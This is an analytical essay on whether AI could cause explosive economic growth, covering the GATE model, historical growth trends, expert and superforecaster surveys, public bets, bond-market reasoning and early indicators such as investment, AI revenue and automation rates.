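Potlogea and Ho report that with GATE's default settings, growth can exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. Growth above 30 percent requires AI to do 50 to 70 percent of tasks. The bottleneck formula suggests why growth is so fast so early. At GATE's σ of about 0.6, unlimited AI work on 30 percent of tasks would raise output about 2.5-fold if workers moved freely, as much as five years of 20 percent growth. Much of the early growth in GATE may therefore be a level effect that arrives very quickly.

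With the default settings, the simulation also predicts growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. They tried to slow the simulated growth by assuming that developers capture only part of the benefit of their research, that investors see a 50 percent chance that AI can never do more than 30 percent of tasks, and that displaced workers cannot move to other work. With all three assumptions, growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks, and it became explosive around full automation.

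This shows that growth in GATE stays fast under several kinds of friction. But every version assumes that AI will eventually be able to do everything and that companies will adopt it with almost no delay, and none includes the extra difficulty of physical work. The investment results also suggest that the model is missing something important. The first two changes reduce the best level of AI investment in the first year from 24 to about 15 percent of world output, while real investors spend less than 1 percent. Potlogea and Ho can't identify the main reason for the gap. They think investors are probably spending too little, but accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see.

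### Assumptions that give 2, 10 or 50 percent

The table combines the calculations above. The first two rows show growth on top of the usual rate. The rows on nine tenths of tasks assume that σ = 0.5 and that workers move freely. The last two rows assume 25 percent saving and 5 percent depreciation.

| Assumption | Growth per year | What happens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Free, unlimited software within ten years, σ = 0.5 | 0.2 points extra | Extra growth ends |
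| Unlimited cognitive work within ten years, σ = 0.3, workers stay | 1.7 points extra | Extra growth ends |
| Automation continues as in private business | 2.5% by 2075 | Growth rises slowly |
| Whole economy automates like the computer industry | Nearly 10% by 2040 | Growth keeps accelerating unless some tasks stay human |
| AI takes over nine tenths of tasks in 50 years | About 10% | Growth falls to the rate at which people improve |
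| AI takes over nine tenths of tasks in 11 years | About 50% | Growth falls to the rate at which people improve |
| AI can do all work at $56,000 per worker | 10% | Growth continues, and accelerates if research does |
| AI can do all work at $8,700 per worker | 50% | Growth continues, and accelerates if research does |

Growth of 10 percent a year would require either that AI spread through the economy about as fast as automation has spread through the computer industry, or that AI workers be able to do everything at a moderate price. Growth of 50 percent a year would require either much faster automation than in any industry in Jones and Tonetti's data, or very cheap AI workers that can do everything. If people keep a quarter of the tasks and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, output rises at most 7-fold, so growth of 50 percent a year could last no more than about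 five years.

### Law, construction and resources

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine arguments against explosive growth. They judge four of them, including research getting harder and people's preference for human service, very unlikely to prevent it, and the other five unlikely to. If each of those five had an independent 20 percent chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance that at least one would do so is 67 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu think the obstacles are connected, which makes the combined risk smaller, but if AI can do nearly all work, they still put the odds of explosive growth at only about 50 percent.

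Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of their paper, lists regulation, slow automation and the difficulty of making AI do what users intend as the strongest objections. Governments could restrict large training runs, limit the use of data, or require human supervision in courts and hospitals. Requiring a person to approve every decision has the same effect on output as a task AI can't do, and so does an AI too unreliable to work unsupervised. If such problems left a quarter of tasks to people and σ were one third, output would rise at most eightfold, which would mean growth of 23 percent a year over ten years or 11 percent a year over 20.

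Erdil and Besiroglu doubt that regulation would hold for long, because the gains from breaking it would be so large. From the 1780s to the 1840s, England banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers took both abroad. This is good evidence that a country can't easily keep a valuable technology to itself, but weaker evidence about domestic rules, because a hospital or a court can't hide what it does as easily as a smuggler can.

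Construction also takes time, and in GATE the extra cost of adding capital rises with the speed of building. With 5 percent depreciation, growth of 10 percent means adding 15 percent to the capital stock each year, which raises the cost of the new capital by 7.5 percent. Growth of 50 percent means adding 55 percent, which raises the cost by 27.5 percent. To cover this, A would have to be 2.8 instead of 2.2. The extra cost rises even more steeply for chips. The lower growth rate has a precedent in China, which has sustained about 10 percent and briefly reached about 15, although it was catching up with technology that others had already developed.

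Natural resources would limit growth later. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the sunlight reaching Earth carries about 1,000 times as much energy as people use, and that built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. If land use grew in proportion to output, the economy could become somewhat less than 100 times as large before land ran out. Output would grow 100-fold in about 48 years at 10 percent a year, or about 11 years at 50 percent.

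## Why is a new growth regime hard to forecast?

Growth models can produce growth of 2 percent a year or 50 percent, depending on what their users assume about AI, so forecasters also look at history, where two trends imply different forecasts. Output per person in the richest countries, usually represented by the United States, has grown about 2 percent a year for 150 years and shows no sign of speeding up. Growth of world output, however, has accelerated enormously over the last 10,000 years. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives weight to both trends, relying more on the recent one for the near future, because its data are better, and more on the long one for distant dates.

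### How the choice of period decides the forecast

A trend fitted to US data since 1870 gives growth of 2 percent a year, but older data give a very different answer. In the estimates Davidson cites, growth of world output first exceeded 0.03 percent a year in 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent in 1400 and 3 percent shortly after 1900. The first tenfold rise took 6,400 years and the second about 500.

David Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, fitted a power law to world output since 10,000 BCE. On this curve, growth speeds up as the economy gets larger, and output becomes infinite in 2047. A rough version of the curve is

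g = 2/(2047 − year)

where g is the yearly growth rate as a fraction.

| Year | Growth from the formula | Estimated growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5000 BCE | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 1400 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 1910 | 1.5% | About 3% |
| 2026 | 9.5% | About 3% |
| 2040 | 29% | |

The formula fits thousands of years of history, but it predicts that the world economy would now be growing nearly 10 percent a year, far faster than it is. Roodman's full model includes random shocks, so it allows for slow periods, but the current one would have to end very soon for growth to return to the curve. A cruder extrapolation has already failed. It assumes that each tenfold rise in the growth rate is faster than the last by the same factor, so the third should have taken about 40 years and brought growth to 30 percent in the 1940s.

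Robin Hanson's *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) describes the same history as periods of steady growth separated by jumps in the growth rate. In one of Hanson's fits, world output doubled about every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and was heading towards doubling about every six years under industry. Each mode was more than a hundred times as fast as the one before. Another jump of that size would make the economy double within days or weeks. Hanson considered the pattern only weak evidence of such a jump, which seems right, since it rests on two transitions. The pattern also gives no particular support to a forecast of 10 or 50 percent annual growth, because the next mode would be far faster than either.

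Davidson tries to explain why growth accelerated and then stopped accelerating. Until about 1880, more output supported more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Then people began having fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the loop. AI workers could restore it, because companies can build more of them as output grows. Without them, the same theory predicts slower growth as the number of researchers levels off. Davidson therefore considers both explosive growth and stagnation plausible this century.

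### Multiplying by ten or adding three points

The economist Benjamin Jones, who reviewed Davidson's report, agrees that growth once accelerated greatly. One argument for this doesn't rely on ancient statistics. People cannot survive below a certain income, and US income per person is now about 100 times that minimum. At 2 percent a year, income takes about 230 years to rise a hundredfold. Growth at the modern rate therefore cannot have started much before 1800, or incomes at the start would have been too low to survive on.

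Benjamin Jones rejects the idea that a past tenfold rise in the growth rate makes another one plausible. The size of the past rise depends on the early growth rate, which nobody knows well. If early growth was 0.3 percent a year, it rose tenfold to reach 3 percent. If it was 0.03 percent, it rose a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. In every case, growth rose by about three percentage points. Another gain of that size would take world growth from 3 percent to about 6 percent, while another tenfold rise would take it to 30 percent.

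Davidson replied with an imaginary debate among economists in 1600. Growth had by then risen from 0.03 to 0.3 percent, and anyone who expected at most the same gain in percentage points again would have ruled out the 3 percent growth that followed. This is a good reply, but assuming that growth will multiply by ten again has a poor record too, since a simple version of that method wrongly predicted 30 percent growth in the 1940s. There have been too few accelerations to tell from the data whether forecasters should add a similar number of percentage points or multiply by a similar factor. History shows that growth rates can change a great deal, but it isn't enough to predict the size or date of the next change.

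In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate in Asterisk magazine, Clancy and Besiroglu discussed whether AI that could do most or all human work would cause explosive growth. They defined this as growth at least ten times the past century's rate, lasting a decade or more. Besiroglu gave it a 65 percent chance and Clancy 10 to 20 percent. Clancy pointed out that electricity and computers transformed daily life without visibly changing the US growth rate. Besiroglu answered that neither could replace human labour in general, but such an AI could. Their disagreement is partly about whether AI is more like electricity or more like farming, and a longer record of growth rates would not resolve it.

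Clancy returned to the subject in *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (Asterisk, 2026), where he argues that neither side has strong enough arguments to change anyone's mind, so people stay close to their initial beliefs. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median superforecaster initially gave a 5 percent chance that world growth would exceed 15 percent in some year before 2100, while the median AI expert gave 25 percent. The organisers rewarded participants for explaining their reasoning and for predicting the other group's answers. By the end, the superforecasters' median had fallen to 2.5 percent and the experts' had not changed. A follow-up in which 22 people spent 20 to 80 hours each on the other side's arguments did not bring the forecasts together either.

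To move from a probability of 2.5 percent (odds of 1 to 39) to 25 percent (odds of 1 to 3), a forecaster needs evidence that is 13 times as likely if a jump in growth is coming as if it isn't. Higher benchmark scores are much weaker evidence than that, because many sceptics expect them too.

### The yearly chance of a break

A simple statistical model shows why people's starting beliefs matter so much. If yearly growth follows a normal distribution with a mean of 2 percent and a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, growth of 10 percent or more is at least eight standard deviations above the mean. The probability of that in any given year is about 6 × 10^−16, or less than once in a quadrillion years.

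In a survey of experts that Davidson discusses, the mean estimate of yearly growth per person to 2100 was 2.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. If a normal distribution describes the experts' beliefs, average growth of 10 percent is more than seven standard deviations above the mean. But the survey gave them growth rates only for the 20th century, did not mention AI, and did not cover outcomes they considered less than 10 percent likely.

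The tiny probability comes mainly from assuming that growth follows a normal distribution. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom is also bell-shaped but has much heavier tails. With the same centre and a scale of 1, it puts the yearly chance of growth above 10 percent at 0.2 percent, about three trillion times the normal model's estimate. The normal model also fits the historical record badly. US output grew by more than 15 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, when war production put idle workers and factories to use.

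Both distributions assume that the process behind growth stays the same. A structural break is a lasting change in that process. If h is the yearly chance of a break that lifts growth to 10 percent or more, the chance of at least one in ten years is

1 − (1 − h)^10

If h is 1 percent, the chance over a decade is 9.6 percent, and if h is 0.1 percent, it is 1 percent. The normal model's 6 × 10^−16 is negligible next to either figure, so the forecast depends almost entirely on h.

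A long quiet period does little to settle the value of h, the yearly chance of a break. The chance of 150 years without a break is (1 − h)^150, which is 86 percent if h is 0.1 percent and 22 percent if h is 1 percent. Such a period is therefore about four times as likely under the lower value. Someone who started out equally confident in both values would end up about 80 percent confident in the lower one, and would put the chance of a break in the next decade at about 3 percent.

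| Assumption | Chance of a break within ten years |
|---|---|
| Two changes of growth mode in 12,000 years | 0.2% |
| h = 0.1% | 1% |
| The 150-year trend will last about as long again | 6% |
| h = 1% | 10% |
| h = 2%, which gives 150 quiet years a 5% chance | 18% |

The third row uses the rule Scott Alexander recommends for trends of unknown cause, which gives the chance that the trend will end in any way, including a slowdown. The first row counts farming and industry as the two breaks, but neither immediately brought 10 percent growth. The historical record is therefore compatible with a chance of anywhere from well under 1 percent to nearly 20 percent per decade.

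The yearly chance of a new growth regime may change over time, and a forecaster who knows something about AI can do better than assume it is fixed. The forecaster can multiply the chance that AI will be able to do nearly all work within the period by the chance that growth would then jump. Estimates of 50 percent for both give a result of 25 percent, while estimates of 10 and 15 percent give 1.5 percent. Past growth rates are almost no help in estimating the first probability and not much help with the second.

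### Why 10 percent is different from 50

Economies have grown by 10 percent a year many times. Besiroglu's examples are China, Hong Kong, Singapore and South Korea, which did so while catching up with richer countries. They show that people can build factories and change jobs quickly enough for 10 percent growth, but not that anyone can invent new technology that quickly.

Annual economic growth of 50 percent has almost no precedent outside resource booms and recoveries from disaster. Guyana's output grew by more than 60 percent in 2022, when new offshore oil production began in a country of fewer than a million people. A large, varied economy can't grow that way because no single resource could increase its total output by half.

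In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) recommend first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate. Becoming twice as rich would require average growth of 4.7 percent a year, and becoming ten times as rich would require 16.6 percent. By the same arithmetic, growth of 10 percent a year would make people about four times as rich in 15 years, and growth of 50 percent would make them more than 400 times as rich. Someone who finds 10 percent growth believable has no reason yet to believe in 50 percent growth, so a forecast should give them separate probabilities.

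### Whether output statistics would show it

AI could greatly increase production without a matching rise in real GDP, the usual inflation-adjusted measure of output. Statisticians weight each good by its price when they add up output, and prices tend to collapse for whatever becomes easy to produce. Benjamin Jones gives the example of farming, which fell from about half of US output to only a few percent because machines made food so cheap to produce.

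Suppose people spend 5 percent of their money on AI services. The quantity of those services then rises 100-fold, their price falls to 1/200 of what it was, and nothing else changes. Total output rises almost sixfold, from 100 to 595, when measured at the old prices, but only 2.6 percent when measured at the new ones. US statisticians take the geometric mean of two such results, which here gives about a 2.5-fold increase. They also update the prices regularly, which narrows the gap between the two results but makes the total depend on the path that prices took.

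Trammell's broader objection, in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, is that real GDP is a good guide to which of two countries is richer, or which of two decades was more prosperous, but a poor guide to which of two possible technological futures would be better to live in. If Trammell is right, AI could transform people's lives while measured growth stayed modest, so even a correct GDP forecast could be misleading about prosperity.

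Statistics can also exaggerate AI's effect for a while, because building a data centre adds to output whether or not its computers later do anything useful. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) links to a report that AI-related capital spending contributed 1.39 percentage points to US growth in the year to September 2026, which is a lot for an economy that usually grows about 2 percent. But the contribution comes from the increase in spending, so it would disappear if spending levelled off.

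One public bet partly avoids these problems by including a physical measure, energy consumption. According to *Explosive Growth Bet*, Matthew Barnett wins against Ted Sanders if either world output or world energy consumption exceeds its previous yearly peak by 30 percent in a single year before 2043. A jump in energy use would be measurable even if prices fell, but AI could also raise output with little extra energy.

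### How far current forecasts differ

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth. Goldman Sachs economists estimated 1.5 percentage points in March 2023, and Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek estimated 2.8 points two months later. Clancy notes that almost all the economists in the collection expect less than 3 points, while people close to the AI industry expect much more. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the full range of forecasts at 0.1 to 30 points. If an economy would otherwise grow 2 percent a year, the lowest forecast would make it 23 percent larger after ten years, and the highest would make it 16 times as large.

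Cunningham thinks the two camps disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea by asking people between October 2025 and February 2026 to forecast US growth under several scenarios. In the "rapid" scenario, by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and does them as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The table gives median forecasts of yearly growth, with the median 10th and 90th percentiles in brackets.

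| Group | 2025–2029, all scenarios | 2025–2029, rapid scenario | 2045–2049, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% (1.0–7.0%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 5.3% (2.3–9.3%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0–7.0%) |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5–7.1%) |

Even when economists were told to assume extremely capable AI, their median forecast for growth in the late 2040s was only 3.5 percent. Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed mostly about what such AI would do to the economy, rather than about how soon it would arrive. Forecasts also varied more within each group of experts than between groups.

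Progress in AI should change many economists' growth forecasts very little. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14 percent chance. The median economist's 90th percentile for growth in that scenario was 7 percent, which leaves at most a 10 percent chance of anything higher. Multiplying the two gives about a 1.4 percent chance that the rapid scenario happens and brings growth above 7 percent. Even if AI progress led economists to give the rapid scenario a 50 percent chance, the combined chance would be only 5 percent.

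The economists' forecast for the rapid scenario is hard to reconcile with most models of automation. It puts growth one percentage point a year above their overall forecast, which would make output about 1.2 times as large after 20 years. The bottleneck formula discussed earlier gives the same increase if AI does unlimited work on just a third of tasks, even if tasks are poor substitutes for each other and displaced workers never move to other tasks. Economists who forecast so little extra growth must expect very slow adoption or obstacles that the formula leaves out. Their stated reasons for expecting growth to stay close to historical trends included adoption lags, policy responses and infrastructure bottlenecks.

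Forecasters can also agree on a median of 2.5 percent, as in the table's first column, and still disagree about the chance of a jump. A forecaster who sees a 90 percent chance of 2.5 percent growth and a 10 percent chance of 15 percent has the same median as one who expects 2.5 percent growth and considers a jump impossible. For a question about a structural break, the probability of very high growth is far more informative than the median.

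Moll and Imas are very optimistic about AI's abilities but forecast much lower growth than AI company leaders do. They consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a reasonable baseline. In their view, double-digit growth requires five things at once: fast automation across the whole economy, continued high spending on whatever AI produces, enough buyers and investment, no cyberattacks that destroy a lot of value, and AI that speeds up research. If each independently had a 70 percent chance of happening, the chance of all five would be 17 percent.

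That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the conditions are connected. Fast automation would make investment more attractive, for example. The last condition may also be unnecessary, since very cheap AI workers could produce fast growth through investment alone. But Moll and Imas are right that meeting one condition doesn't guarantee meeting the next. They note that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in its "extreme" scenario, although the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has spoken of 10 to 15 percent a year.

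Newer surveys use vaguer questions. In an October Financial Times survey of 94 economists, reported in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美* (冷眸, 2026), 54 percent expected AI to bring significant growth and productivity gains to many or nearly all G20 economies within ten years. Worldwide productivity growth has fallen to about 0.8 percent a year, so an extra half a percentage point could count as significant. Gulf News' *WEF survey* reports that 78 percent of chief economists expect data-centre investment to contribute significantly to world growth, but that is a forecast about construction more than about the work AI will do.

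Forecasts described in dramatic language can also imply fairly modest growth. EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026) reports a forecast by Anthropic's Jack Clark for "singularity-like conditions". If US output is about $32 trillion in 2026, reaching $44 trillion in 2030 takes growth of about 8 percent a year before adjusting for inflation, or perhaps 5 or 6 percent after. The article also says that about 80 percent of each group surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute thought little would change between 2026 and the end of 2030.

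In a November 2026 discussion, Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo disagreed mainly about how soon AI would transform its own development. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion within three years, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In 2023, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated about a 50 percent chance of explosive growth if AI could do nearly all work. If Erdil still holds both views, they imply roughly a one in four chance that full automation arrives by 2040 and leads to explosive growth. Erdil was the more cautious of the two speakers, but this is still far above the median economist's forecast.

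### What bets and market prices reveal

Some of these people have bet on their forecasts. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) describes a bet on whether US real GDP per person will rise at least 15 percent in a single year by the end of 2033. The rise is measured from the previous peak, so a recovery from a recession would not be enough. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth, and Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 against it. EconoTimes reports that Dwarkesh Patel has since taken the fast-growth side and Hanson has taken the other.

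At those odds, the bet breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20 percent. Over about seven years, that is roughly 3 percent a year, higher than any rate in the table of structural breaks. Anyone betting on fast growth therefore needs evidence about AI, because the bet would be a bad one based on the historical record alone. The winners would also value the money less if everyone had just become much richer, so anyone making that bet for profit would need to believe the chance is well above 20 percent.

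Bond markets allow a similar calculation with far more money. People who expect to be much richer later have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher interest. A standard formula for this is

r = ρ + θg

where r is the interest rate after inflation, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, ρ measures impatience, and θ measures how quickly extra money loses its value to people as they get richer. The table assumes that ρ is 1 percent and that everyone is certain growth will continue at the given rate. It also shows share prices as a multiple of next year's dividends, using the formula 1/(r − g), which assumes that dividends grow as fast as the economy.

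| Expected growth | Interest rate, θ = 1 | Interest rate, θ = 2 | Share price multiple, θ = 1 | Share price multiple, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3% | 5% | 100 | 33 |
| 10% | 11% | 21% | 100 | 9 |
| 50% | 51% | 101% | 100 | 2 |

In 2025, ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds paid about 2 percent a year. Investors who were confident of 10 percent growth within a few years would have demanded much more. This low rate is therefore good evidence that most investors did not expect a jump soon.

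Low interest rates are weak evidence that investors considered a jump in growth impossible. With θ = 1, a 10 percent chance that growth will be 10 percent rather than 2 percent raises the one-year interest rate by only about three-quarters of a point. Central banks, government borrowing and inflation fears can easily move rates by that much. Borrowing by AI companies can also push rates up, even if the data centres they build never pay off. A moderate rise in rates would therefore be hard to interpret, but a rise to 10 percent after inflation would be strong evidence that investors expect a jump.

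Share prices are even harder to interpret. Faster growth raises future dividends, but it also raises the interest rate investors use to value those dividends. If θ is 1, the two effects cancel out, and if θ is 2, faster growth makes shares cheaper relative to dividends. A rise in the whole market is therefore not a reliable sign that investors expect a growth explosion.

The prices of individual companies mainly show which ones investors expect to profit from AI. Goldman Sachs forecasts that Anthropic will have $636 billion in revenue in 2030. That would make it one of the largest companies in the world, but it is less than half a percent of likely world output that year. Investors can believe this forecast and still expect the economy to grow 2 or 3 percent a year.

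### Early signs

GDP is a poor early sign of a new growth regime. US growth varies by about 2 percentage points from year to year, so the average over n years has a standard error of about 2/√n points. Detecting a lasting rise of one point, at two standard errors, takes 16 years. Coey describes growth forecasts in which AI raises output by only 4 percent by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. A jump of eight points would be obvious within a year or two, but only after it had begun, which is too late for a forecast.

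Investment should rise earlier, because AI workers need chips, power and often robots. If total investment rose from about a quarter of world output to 30 or 35 percent and stayed there, the economy would build up capital much faster than usual. AI spending that only replaces other investment would not have this effect. But a bubble would also raise investment, so the increase is weak evidence of a new growth regime unless customers are paying for what the new equipment produces.

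AI revenue measures that more directly. It also avoids part of the problem with GDP, because a service whose price collapses brings in less money unless people buy much more of it. Suppose AI developers' revenue is $100 billion in 2026, and world output is $120 trillion and would otherwise grow 5 percent a year in current dollars. The yearly increase in AI revenue would pass 8 percent of world output in 2031 if revenue triples every year, or in 2035 if it doubles. In both cases, revenue would pass $1 trillion at least two years earlier, giving forecasters some warning.

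These dates are only a rough guide to economic growth. Some AI revenue will replace what customers used to pay other companies, and some will pay for chips and electricity, so not all of it adds to output. But customers may also gain far more from AI than they pay for it. Revenue growth would be a stronger sign of economic growth if customers' own output also rose.

The third sign is that production requires less human work. In US private business, machines have taken over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the earlier example, that rate would have to be 4.5 percent for 10 percent growth and 19 percent for 50 percent growth. Statistical agencies could measure this by asking the same companies every year which tasks still need a person and how often people have to correct or approve AI's work.

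Employment figures are a poor substitute, because people who lose one task to AI can move to another. Even in the rapid scenario, the economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected the share of American adults in the labour force to fall only from 62 to 55 percent by 2050, with about half of that decline due to AI. The decline due to AI would be less than 0.2 points a year, too little to distinguish from the effects of ordinary changes in the population.

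These signs matter more in combination than individually. If investment rises but revenue does not, companies are probably building too much. If both rise while people remain just as necessary, AI is more likely to bring a temporary boost than a new growth regime. A jump becomes much more likely if human involvement also falls quickly, especially in physical work such as construction and chip production, where worker shortages would otherwise limit how fast companies can build more AI.
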